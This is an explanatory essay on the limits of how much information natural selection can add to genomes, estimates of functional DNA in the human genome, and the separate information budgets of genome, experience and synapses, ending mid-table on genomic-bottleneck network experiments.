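The strength of selection cancels out. An allele that starts in one organism in a thousand needs deaths equal to 6.9 times the population to reach fixation, and it gains 10 bits. With an advantage of 1 percent this takes about 1,400 generations, and with 10 percent about 140, but the total number of deaths is almost the same. As de Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Kimura pointed out that Haldane's cost of selection is exactly the information gained. (Haldane's figure is in nats.)

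Kimura could therefore convert genetic load, measured in deaths per generation, into bits per generation. He used a load of 0.199, derived from what he called the principle of minimum genetic load, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the beginning of the Cambrian period. This estimate depends on the assumed load and on evolution having kept to this standard rate throughout.

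De Vladar and Barton add that the link between cost and information holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genomes in their offspring. Suppose useful alleles of two genes are spreading. In an asexual species, they usually arise in separate family lines, which compete. With recombination, both can end up in the same organisms, and the death of an organism that lacks both helps both to spread.

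### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden nevertheless argued in 1995 that a similar limit applies to sexual species. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to the original paper, restates and defends the argument. His measure, genetic information in the phenotype, depends on how narrowly a species' observable traits are specified. If half of species A has blue eyes and half has brown, while all of species B has blue eyes, B has one bit more. B also has one bit more if both species weigh 50 kilograms on average but the standard deviation is 10 kilograms in A and 5 kilograms in B.

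If each pair has b offspring on average, two of them must replace the parents, so selection can pick at most 2 out of every b. Worden's limit on the long-term gain is therefore about

$$\log_2\frac{b}{2}\ \text{bits per generation},$$

which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. All the traits of the species have to share this total. Harmful mutations and the wait for useful ones reduce it further. A species can exceed the limit briefly if it recovers something it had lost. For example, descendants of a mole whose genome still contained the instructions for eyes could regain them within a few generations.

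Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and increases fitness by 20 percent. Only about one organism in a trillion would have it by chance, so it must evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits that each increase fitness by 2 percent. One organism in 16 has the first step by chance, and the descendants of these organisms need about 130 generations to become half of the population. Ten such steps, one after another, take about 1,300 generations, so selection adds about 0.03 bits per generation.

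He also applies the limit to brains. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each of the 100 million generations over which animal brains have evolved, it could contain at most about 10 million bits. Since human brains grew rapidly only in the last 2 million years, he concludes that at most a few percent of their design is new.

### MacKay's model of sex

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for sexual species in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good sites. In each generation, the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies before reproducing (truncation selection).

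Without sex, a child is a copy of its parent with a few mutations. More mutations create more variation for selection to act on, but once most sites in the genome are good, most mutations do harm. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about 1 bit per generation.

With sex, the variety comes from recombination. Suppose the genome has 100 million sites and they start out at random. The average organism has 50 million good sites, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 good sites. The survivors mate, recombination makes their children almost as varied as before, and the next cull adds about 4,000 more. If f is the share of good sites, the gain per generation is roughly

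$$0.8\sqrt{G\,f(1-f)}\ \text{good sites}.$$

With these gains, the population needs about 2√G generations, or 20,000, to make every site good, provided it is large enough not to lose good alleles by chance. Each site goes from even odds of being good to certainty, which is a gain of 1 bit, so the total is 100 million bits, or 5,000 per generation on average. At 1 bit per generation, the same change would take 100 million generations.

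If we measure information as the KL divergence from even odds, the first cull adds only 0.46 bits over the whole genome, because it raises the frequency of good alleles only from 50 to 50.004 percent. The second cull adds 1.4 bits and the third 2.3, because the same shift in frequency adds more information at a site that is already further from even odds. The gain from one cull can exceed 1 bit because a sexual organism has two parents and four grandparents who all survived selection, and so on back, whereas an asexual organism has only one ancestor in each generation.

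### The dispute over additive fitness

Worden's first objection is that MacKay never defined the information in a genome. Adding up the good sites requires an observer who knows which sites are good, and the total need not correspond to anything visible in the organism. This objection is fair, but the KL divergence from a random genome requires no such observer and gives an average rate of the same order as MacKay's.

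The second objection is to treating fitness as a sum over sites. The way a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so one good site can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if any of its enzymes fails, which Worden takes to mean that fitness is at the very least a product of the contributions of different genes. He also points out that MacKay's model has only G + 1 levels of fitness. An organism's fitness would then specify only about log₂ G bits, or 27 for 100 million sites, unless enormous numbers of different organisms were equally fit.

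These objections are weaker than they seem. MacKay's result depends on how much the organisms vary, so the sites don't need to have exactly equal effects. The effects can also multiply instead of adding, as long as no factor is zero. If every good site multiplies fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good sites are still the fittest, so truncation selection keeps the same ones as it would if the effects added.

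Selection can exceed Worden's limit even without truncation selection, which is unrealistic because real survival depends partly on luck. Suppose 10,000 traits each have two equally common versions that organisms inherit independently, and the better version of each trait multiplies the number of offspring by 1.002. After 2,300 generations, each better version has a frequency of 99 percent. By Worden's measure, the species has gained about 9,200 bits, or 4 per generation. At the start, the standard deviation of fitness is only about 10 percent of the average, so pairs with four offspring could sustain this selection. Worden's formula limits such pairs to 1 bit per generation.

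MacKay traced the disagreement to Worden's assumption that an organism's genes determine its chance of having children in absolute terms, regardless of its competitors. Worden considers this irrelevant, but the example with 10,000 traits shows why it matters. An organism with the better version of every trait would have about 22,000 times as many offspring as the average organism at the start, which is impossible for most species. But no such organism exists at the start, and those that do exist need only have more offspring than their competitors.

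Worden's argument is stronger where a part is useless without the others. When the effect of one site depends on another, biologists call it epistasis, and Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, describe it as ubiquitous. They discuss the standard NK model, in which a population starts with a random genome and evolves through one beneficial mutation after another. If sites don't interact, the population always ends up with the best possible genome, but if every site interacts with every other, a genome of 5 million DNA letters typically stops improving after about 17 mutations, because any further single change would do harm. Specifying 17 changes out of the 15 million possible ones takes only about 400 bits.

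Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. Hledík and colleagues cite genome-wide association studies, which compare many individuals' DNA to find variants linked to a trait. In these studies, traits commonly depend on many sites, each with a small effect. This supports MacKay, who assumed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome. But the studies cover only variants that exist in a species today, so they cannot show that the first eye or a new enzyme evolved this way. Hledík and colleagues also note that recombination can hinder adaptation that depends on particular combinations of alleles.

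MacKay's rate also requires a large supply of variation. His population starts with both alleles common at every site and uses up that variation in 20,000 generations. After that, new alleles have to come from mutation, which is slow. A rate of thousands of bits per generation may therefore be possible for a while but hard to sustain for 500 million years.

### A limit that grows with the population

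Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on the information selection can add that doesn't depend on how genes combine to produce fitness. They measure this information as the KL divergence from a population without selection, at three levels: the frequencies of all genotypes, the genotype of a randomly chosen organism, and an observable trait. Each level can contain at most as much information as the one before, so a limit on the first also applies to the other two over the whole course of evolution.

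The cost of selection in one generation is

$$C=\sum_g x_g w_g\log_2 w_g,$$

where x_g is the share of organisms with genotype g and w_g is their fitness relative to the average. This is the KL divergence of the parents that selection favours from parents picked at random. If half the population has all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and the cost is 1 bit. The information gained in one generation is then at most

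$$\Delta D\le kN\,C,$$

averaged over the possible courses of evolution. Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. The population size appears because each of the N offspring requires a separate choice of parents, and selection influences every choice. In a sexual population of 10,000, a cost of 1 bit could in principle bring a gain of 20,000 bits.

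Populations come close to this limit only when selection on each site is weak. If one organism in an asexual population of 100 has a new mutation, the mutation is certain to become fixed only if no other organism reproduces. That takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of selection. The gain is also 6.64 bits, so each bit of selection adds only one bit of information. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits because they left out chance in finite populations.

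With an advantage of about 0.8 percent, the mutation's chance of fixation rises only from 1 percent to 2 percent. This adds 0.0056 bits of information at a total cost of selection of about 0.000058 bits, so the information gained is nearly 100 times the cost. Gaining 6.64 bits would take about 1,180 such mutations, at a combined cost of 0.07 bits, provided that they don't interfere with each other. Most of the cost of strong selection comes from making the mutation spread faster, which doesn't change the final result.

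Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining sites, where each good allele raised fitness by 1 percent. The population settled at 88 bits of information, with a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. The 88 bits amount to 0.088 bits per site, which means a typical site had the good allele about two thirds of the time. Selection would be hard to detect at any one site, but the average organism had about 670 good alleles, whereas chance would give 500 with a standard deviation of 16.

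They calculate that a species with a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits could gain 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the most the human genome could hold. They consider this unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains. *A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (2015) also argues that variation in fitness should limit the rate, specifically the part that comes from adding up the effects of separate genes.

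### Whether Kimura's number measures information

Peck and Waxman question whether these calculations measure the information that selection creates. Suppose a species has only two possible genotypes, and the fitter one starts out in one organism in a million. By Kimura's formula, selection creates about 20 bits if that genotype spreads to the whole species. But with only two possibilities, the species' genotype can convey at most 1 bit about its environment, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

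They also object more broadly that information is a relationship between two things, such as an organism and its environment, and that a change in gene frequencies over time does not measure this relationship. They make the same objection to Frank's *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), which measures accumulated information by adding the KL divergences in both directions between the populations before and after selection. If the frequency of the fitter of two genotypes rises from 25 to 75 percent, Frank's measure gives 1.6 bits.

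The objection holds for stored and transmitted information. But Kimura's number is still a valid count of selected information, because a one-in-a-million outcome carries about 20 bits no matter how few alternatives there are.

Kimura's total of 100 million bits could be much larger than the amount of information stored in the genome. If each new allele began as a single copy in a population of 10,000, its fixation would count as 13.3 bits, and the total would correspond to about 7.5 million replacements. If each replacement changed a single DNA letter, which can store at most 2 bits, the genome would hold at most 15 million bits from them.

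Peck and Waxman also criticize the divergence used by Hledík and colleagues, because it depends on what mutation would do without selection. If mutation makes the favoured allele very rare, its fixation can again count as more than 1 bit. Epistasis is another problem. In the NK model with the strongest interactions, selection changes about 17 letters of a random genome and then prevents any further change. The result can diverge from a fully random genome by millions of bits. The divergence would start small, because a population without selection would also resemble its ancestor at first, and it would grow as mutations scrambled that population. The final number would mostly reflect how well selection preserves a sequence, even one that arose by accident.

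Their alternative, reproductive information, is always within 4 bits of

$$\log_2\frac{\Omega}{Q},$$

where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and Q is the number that are at least as fit as the one observed. With two possible genotypes, this formula gives at most 1 bit. It is the same quantity as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, with fitness as the ranking. It doesn't depend on the population's history, but someone has to estimate how many of the possible types would be fitter, which is very hard for whole genomes.

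### Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte bound

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses the limit of 1 bit per generation to estimate how much useful DNA a mammal can have. He argued that every harmful mutation, even a mild one, leads to about one death, because milder mutations spread to more organisms before killing one. Copying errors affect about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. He reasoned that if selection can provide only 1 bit per generation, it can protect only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

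Yudkowsky then simulated a sexual population to check his calculation, and the results didn't match it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information the population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post advising readers not to cite his calculation, because the whole human genome might be meaningful if Dai's result held in general.

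Population genetics supports the simulation. According to De Vladar and Barton, selection can maintain at most about 1/μ sites in an asexual species, where μ is the mutation rate per site, but up to 1/μ² in a sexual species with free recombination. At the mutation rate Yudkowsky uses, the second limit is millions of times the size of the human genome. The limit is higher with recombination because recombination can bring many harmful mutations together in one organism, so that a single death removes them all.

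Yudkowsky withdrew his own calculation but still accepted the speed limit, partly because species don't appear to gain thousands of bits per generation. In the comments, he wrote that he couldn't see how killing half of a randomly mixed population could add more than 1 bit to its allele frequencies. In MacKay's model, the first cull adds no more than 1 bit, but the second does. The limit may still describe the pace of most evolution, but the proof by Hledík and colleagues allows much faster gains.

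The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that the post confused two kinds of information. Suppose random processes generate most of a program's code, and a programmer can choose only a limited number of bits. Every bit of the finished program could still have a function, because the programmer's choices can depend on the random code around them. Aaronson later acknowledged that the 25-megabyte bound rested on copying errors, which this example doesn't address. But the distinction applies to the speed limit, since a genome can contain far more bits of functional DNA than selection has chosen.

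## What genomes and digital organisms show has accumulated

Biologists estimate how much information selection has actually put into a genome by comparing DNA sequences and looking for the parts that selection protects. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which take up 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, at 2 bits each. Most human cells carry two copies, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

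A genome, like a file of weights, can be far larger than the information it contains. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, mention that the lungfish genome is 60 times larger than the human one. They also cite estimates that half to two thirds of human DNA consists of inactivated transposable elements, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome.

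### Three ways to estimate the functional share

Harmful mutations tend to disappear, so DNA that matters changes more slowly than DNA that doesn't. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in insertions and deletions. Without selection, these mutations would land at random, and the lengths of the intact stretches between them would follow a predictable distribution. Real genomes have many more long stretches than this distribution predicts, and the excess shows how much of the genome selection has protected.

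Humans and mice share about 69 million letters of protected DNA. Humans and horses, whose genomes have diverged less, share about 111 million, because species gain and lose functional DNA over time. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of today's functional DNA outside protein-coding sequences appeared or disappeared within about 130 million years. They extrapolate to zero divergence and conclude that selection currently protects 8.2 percent of the human genome (range 7.1 to 9.2 percent). The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant.

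*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead used genetic differences among living people. Harmful variants rarely become common, so DNA under selection has an excess of rare variants. Di and colleagues estimate that about 9 percent of mutations in noncoding DNA are harmful, or 7.7 percent after a correction for bias. Around four fifths of these reduce fitness by less than 0.1 percent. The agreement with Rands and colleagues is encouraging, although their figure is a share of letters rather than mutations. Comparisons of 240 mammal species have given somewhat higher estimates. Di and colleagues cite 10.7 percent, while *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* cites about 13 percent, with 3.5 percent passing a strict statistical test.

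In 2012 the ENCODE project, which maps biochemical activity across the human genome, classified 80 percent of the genome as functional. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or certain proteins attached to it. But such activity doesn't necessarily help the organism. Koonin (2016), in *The meaning of biological information*, suggests that cells copy nearly all their DNA into RNA at least occasionally because selection in small populations is too weak to remove accidental signals that start the copying.

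Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, argued against the 80 percent figure on the basis of mutational load, the loss of fitness caused by harmful mutations. If n letters are functional and each suffers a harmful mutation with probability μ per generation, the average number of children per person needed to keep the population constant is

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\mu)^n}\approx e^{2\mu n}.$$

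Even with the lowest mutation rate Graur considered, a genome that was 80 percent functional would require 102 children per couple. Graur took four per couple as the most a human population could tolerate, which limits the functional share to about 15 percent. (The paper originally gave 25 percent, but a *Corrigendum* (2019) restored a missing factor of 2.)

The argument proves too much, however. Graur calculates that if more than 20 percent of mutations in functional DNA were harmful, the limit would fall below 2 percent, which is clearly too low. Graur infers that few such mutations are harmful. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues instead reject the comparison behind the formula, which measures everyone against a person with no harmful mutations at all. With 5 percent of the genome functional and a 1 percent fitness cost per mutation, the probability that a given person has none is about e⁻³²⁰.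 They compare the average person with the fittest one likely to exist among a billion people, whose relative fitness is about

$$e^{5\sqrt{nus}},$$

where n is now the number of functional sites, each counted once for both copies of the genome, u is the harmful mutation rate per site and s is the cost of each mutation. Even if the whole genome were functional, a cost of 0.1 percent per mutation would make the fittest person only 1.9 times as fit as the average. A cost of 1 percent would raise this to 7.4. As in MacKay's model, organisms have to outcompete only rivals that exist. Mutational load therefore can't rule out a large functional share, and the case for 8 percent rests on the genetic comparisons.

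### Which kind of function holds selected bits

Graur distinguishes what a piece of DNA merely does from the effects that selection has shaped and maintains. Only selected effects count toward a total of selected bits, but even DNA that has them may contain little information. *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution* (Graur, 2016) separates literal DNA, in which the order of the letters is under selection, from indifferent DNA, in which only the presence of the sequence matters. Suppose a gene works only if the spacer next to it is exactly 1,000 letters long, but any letters will do. Picking that length from 1,024 possible lengths takes 10 bits, while specifying all the letters would take 2,000.

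*High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a 2026 paper on the roundworm *C. elegans*, reports that selection removes most large insertions, deletions and rearrangements, even when they fall between genes. It suggests that more of the genome may matter than changes to single letters indicate. If much of that DNA matters only for its length or spacing, the functional share of the genome could rise substantially with little effect on the number of bits.

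### Information at a single site

For literal DNA, the standard measure of the information at one site is 2 bits minus the entropy of the letters found there in functional versions of the sequence:

$$I=2-\sum_{x}f_x\log_2\frac{1}{f_x},$$

where f_x is the share of versions with the letter x. If 100 functional versions of a gene all have C at a certain site, the entropy is zero and the site holds 2 bits. If another site has A in 40 versions, G in 30, C in 20 and T in 10, the entropy is 1.85 bits and the site holds only 0.15.

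The result depends on which versions biologists compare. A small sample tends to understate the entropy, so Weir, Eaton and Rice subtract a correction from the information at each site (*Challenging the spliceosome machine*, 2006). Closely related species also share some letters only because mutations haven't had time to change them. Koonin therefore recommends weighting sequences by their place in the family tree. For rough estimates, he assumes that the average site under selection has half the maximum entropy, which leaves 1 bit of information.

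Mutation can also make a genome appear to contain information. *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) points out that some measures are positive even without selection, because mutation makes some types more common than others. Suppose mutation alone would leave DNA with 30 percent A, 30 percent T, 20 percent C and 20 percent G, roughly the mix in human DNA. The formula would assign 0.03 bits to every unselected site, or about 90 million bits to the whole genome. Measuring the divergence from what mutation alone would produce removes this error.

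Adding up the information at each site gives the right total only if the sites are independent. Suppose two letters must pair up for a molecule to fold, so the only functional combinations are AT, TA, CG and GC, all equally common. All four letters are equally common at each site, so the formula gives zero bits for each. But only 4 of the 16 possible combinations work, so the pair holds 2 bits. Testing mutations one at a time overestimates the information, because any single change breaks the pair. Both sites then look fully conserved, and the sum is 4 bits.

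This kind of overcount can be enormous. In the NK model with the strongest interactions, every letter ends up under selection, so counting 2 bits per letter would give 10 million bits for a genome of 5 million letters. Peck and Waxman consider that total implausible because selection changed only about 17 letters.

### Direct measurements in evolving programs

Researchers can test every mutation in a small computer program, which nobody can do for an animal's genome. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, used Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. They kept 3,600 programs, each with 100 instructions drawn from a set of 28, so each instruction could hold up to log₂ 28, or about 4.81 bits. Each instruction had a 1 percent chance of changing when copied. The ancestral program could copy itself but consisted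 mostly of filler. Its descendants could earn extra processor time by computing with numbers supplied by the environment.

To measure the information in the dominant program, the researchers replaced each instruction in turn with every alternative and ran each mutant. If 14 of the 28 possible instructions work at a site, that site holds 1 bit. They also tested programs with up to eight random changes, including a billion with exactly eight, to see how quickly the share of working programs fell. From this trend, they estimated what share of all possible 100-instruction programs would work as well as the original. The negative logarithm of that share is the information, including the effects of interactions between instructions. Peck and Waxman note that this measure resembles their own.

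Between generations 2,991 and 3,194, the programs went through a major transition in which a new "gene" appeared. Their information rose from 237 to 264 bits, or about 0.13 bits per generation. The researchers chose this period because of the transition, so the rate is not typical. The 27-bit gain is also uncertain, since it would be 31 bits if they ignored interactions and 14 if they left beneficial mutants out of the count of working programs. The reported error in the fitted curve alone shifts each total by about 9 bits.

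Adami and colleagues argue that information must always increase in a large asexual population in a fixed environment, because selection removes any mutation that damages it. They expect exceptions when populations are small, environments change or organisms reproduce sexually. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes a later Avida run of 14,000 generations in which the measured information rose at first but sometimes fell afterwards. The paper attributes these fluctuations to the high mutation rate, an average of 1.5 changes per program in each generation.

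Avida also makes it unusually easy to decide which genomes are equivalent. Standish, in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, points out that Avida's programs interact only by reproducing at different rates. In Tierra, a similar system, a program's success depends on which others are present, so researchers have to test programs against one another. The success of most living things also depends on which others are present.

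### How much a genome can keep

The longer a genome is, the less likely it is to be copied without error. If copying changes each letter with probability R, a genome of ℓ letters is copied intact with probability (1 − R)^ℓ, a formula that *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* uses to calculate mutational load. At Avida's error rate, a program of 100 instructions has a 37 percent chance of being copied intact. If it needed every instruction, the intact version would have to make at least 2.7 times as many copies as its mutants to avoid dying out. For a program of 1,000 instructions, the figure would be about 23,000 times as many.

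In general, if an intact genome makes σ times as many copies as a damaged one, selection can maintain it only when

$$\ell<\frac{\ln\sigma}{R}$$

approximately. de Vladar and Barton explain that, in models of this kind, the reproductive rate limits how much information can persist in the face of mutation.

The mutation rate that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use implies about 77 new mutations per child. If 8 percent are harmful, each child has about six new harmful mutations, within the range of 2.1 to 10 cited in *The Case for Junk DNA*. Only about one child in 400 would have none, so a species that reproduced by cloning would need roughly 400 children per parent to keep a lineage from gaining harmful mutations. Recombination makes this unnecessary, because a child can inherit fewer harmful mutations than either parent has.

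Selection must therefore remove about six harmful mutations per child to keep the genome from getting worse. Di and colleagues cite studies in which nearly 80 percent of mutations that alter a protein are harmful and less than 1 percent are beneficial. Most selection therefore preserves existing information, and it can preserve it for a long time. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of protein-coding DNA would take more than a billion years to turn over.

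The selection needed to preserve information adds up over time. In the simulation by Hledík and colleagues, maintaining the same 88 bits for a million generations would take 1,200 bits of selection.

### A range for the human genome

Multiplying the number of protected letters by the information per letter gives several possible totals for what selection maintains in the human genome:

| Letters counted | Number (millions) | Bits per letter | Total (million bits) |
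|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved between humans and chickens | 29 | 2 | 59 |
| Strongly conserved across mammals | 101 | 2 | 201 |
| 8.2 percent of the genome | 254 | 1 | 254 |
| 8.2 percent of the genome | 254 | 2 | 508 |
| 13 percent of the genome | 403 | 2 | 806 |

The lowest total, 59 million bits, comes from Retelska, Beaudoing and colleagues (2007), in *Vertebrate conserved non coding DNA regions have a high persistence length*. They estimated what fraction of mutations selection had removed from each class of matching DNA, then multiplied that fraction by the number of letters in the class. For example, a stretch of 100 letters from which selection had removed half the mutations counted as 50 fully conserved letters. The total counts only information still shared with chickens, so it leaves out everything that evolved in the human lineage after it split from the chicken lineage.

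The highest total, 806 million bits, assumes that selection fully specifies every letter under any constraint and that the letters contribute independently. Many of these letters can probably vary somewhat, so 1 bit each is more realistic. With the 8.2 percent estimate, that gives about 250 million bits, or 32 megabytes.

A plausible range is therefore 60 million to 800 million bits, or roughly 7 to 100 megabytes. Kimura's theoretical estimate of 100 million bits falls within it. The true total could lie outside this range, because strong interactions between sites could make even the lowest count too high, and very weak selection could add information that none of these counts include. If every letter in the genome held 0.088 bits, the average per site in the simulation by Hledík and colleagues, the total would be about 270 million bits, even though no letter would look conserved.

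## Genome, experience and synapses as separate budgets

Selection maintains 60 million to 800 million bits in the human genome, but these specify the whole body, and only some of them shape the brain. After birth, the brain also takes in information through the senses and stores what it learns mainly by changing its synapses, the connections through which nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another. The synapses could hold thousands of times more information than the genome and a lifetime of experience supply together, yet comparisons of brains with neural networks often treat just one of these three quantities as "the information in the brain".

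### What the synapses could hold

Stronger synapses are larger, so researchers can estimate how many bits a synapse stores from how precisely the brain controls its size. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, from electron microscope images. In a few places, one neuron's output fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in each pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

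The two sizes were nearly identical in most of these pairs, with a typical variation of 8.3 percent, compared with 39 percent for synapses that the same fibre made on different branches. Sizes across the whole block varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into this range, each roughly 17 percent larger than the one before, which gives 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26). The sample was only 17 pairs from three animals.

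Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analyzed the same block with a different method and found 24 sizes, give or take 5. That makes 4.59 bits if all sizes are equally common, or 4.1 bits with the frequencies they observed. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other brain regions or other species.

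For the human brain, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits each to get 500 trillion bits, or about 60 terabytes. The number of synapses is uncertain. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, mentions estimates from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the total could be ten times smaller or larger.

This total is a count of possible states, like the size of a file of weights. An observer who could inspect every synapse could read that many bits, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through neural activity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore treats such counts as upper limits and uses models of whole networks to estimate how much a brain could store and retrieve. The difference between the upper limit and what a network can store and retrieve can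 be large. For example, a 16-bit parameter in a language model holds only about 3.6 bits of random data.

Multiplying by the number of synapses also assumes that they are independent, but the pairs that Bartol and colleagues measured are not. Two synapses that always end up the same size hold 4.7 bits in total, not 9.4. Measuring how much information synapses contain would require calculating the mutual information between a brain's experiences and its connections. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) states that there was no theoretical framework for this, and derives approximations for a simple model of a memory network.

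### What a lifetime of experience supplies

Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye could therefore transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Circuits in the retina compress the signal at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve.

Human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist hits ten keys per second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries about 1 bit. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in its 65-bit arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count only differences that change the outcome of the task, so they include which key a typist hits but not how hard.

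In a 1986 analysis that Merkle summarizes, the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured how much people remember. In the experiments, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. Landauer often subtracted the score of people who had never seen the material, to remove what anyone could guess. People retained about 2 bits per second, whatever the material.

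These rates differ so much because they measure different things. In one memory contest event, competitors memorize the order of a shuffled deck of cards, which contains 226 bits. A record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. In that time, the cones of one eye could transmit 20 billion bits. Nearly all of that capacity goes to details irrelevant to the order of the deck, such as the exact shade of each patch of card, which neighbouring cones signal almost identically. At Landauer's rate, an ordinary person would retain about 25 bits in the same time.

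Over a lifetime, the totals are:

| Quantity | Bits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye, for 100 years | 5 billion billion | Signals the cells could transmit |
| Synaptic strengths | 500 trillion | States the synapses could be in |
| Experience at 10 bits per second, for 100 years | 32 billion | Details a person could take in and report |
| Human genome | 6.2 billion | All the letters, at 2 bits each |
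| Landauer's estimate | somewhat over 1 billion | Memories that tests can detect |

The figure of 32 billion bits, about 4 gigabytes, assumes that a person learns at 10 bits per second without ever sleeping or forgetting. Merkle considers Landauer's estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer limited its scope in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Mollica and Piantadosi estimate in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019) that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, most of them about the meanings of words and very few about grammar.

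People may learn a great deal from their senses without being able to report it, but Zheng and Meister argue that this learning amounts to few bits. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general features of natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe, and they are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

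But the kitten example covers only one simple statistic. A language model could likewise learn how common each word is in well under a million bits, yet learning which words fit which contexts may take billions. The visual world also has complicated patterns, such as how thousands of kinds of objects look from different angles. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly proposed how unconscious learning could exceed 10 bits per second. So 32 billion bits is a generous limit on what people can deliberately memorize, but it is not a proven limit on everything experience changes in the brain.

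If we accept the limit anyway, the genome and experience together supply at most 38 billion bits, while the synapses could hold about 13,000 times as much. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room for redundant or inefficient storage.

### Why the genome must hold rules

Many animals need working circuits almost from birth. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and a mouse fostered by another species still digs like its biological parents.

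A small genome can list the connections of a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and so about 91,000 possible connections, which take one bit each to mark as present or absent. Its genome can hold 200 million bits. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that listing the cortex's connections would take at least a quadrillion bits. That is about 160,000 times what the human genome can hold.

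Zador concludes that the genome compresses the brain's wiring into rules, and he calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Other rules can use chemical markers on the surfaces of neurons, so that one type of cell connects only to certain other types.

The argument rules out a complete list of connections in the genome, but it doesn't imply that innate abilities are simple. A short program can produce complicated behaviour, just as the short rules of chess and a training program can produce AlphaZero. The genome also doesn't have to specify every bit in a list of connections, because many of those bits may depend on accidents of growth that don't affect behaviour. It can leave other details to experience. According to Zador, rats are born with a tendency to form a mental map when they explore, and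 what goes into the map depends on where they live.

### Small networks that generate large ones

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They gave every neuron in a large network a label of binary digits. A much smaller network, which played the role of the genome, took the labels of two neurons and computed the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the large network's weights.

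To find a good genome, they trained the large network for several steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used its imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point and repeated the process. They then measured how well a freshly generated network performed before any training of its own:

| Task | Reduction in parameters | Accuracy before learning | Ordinary network after training |
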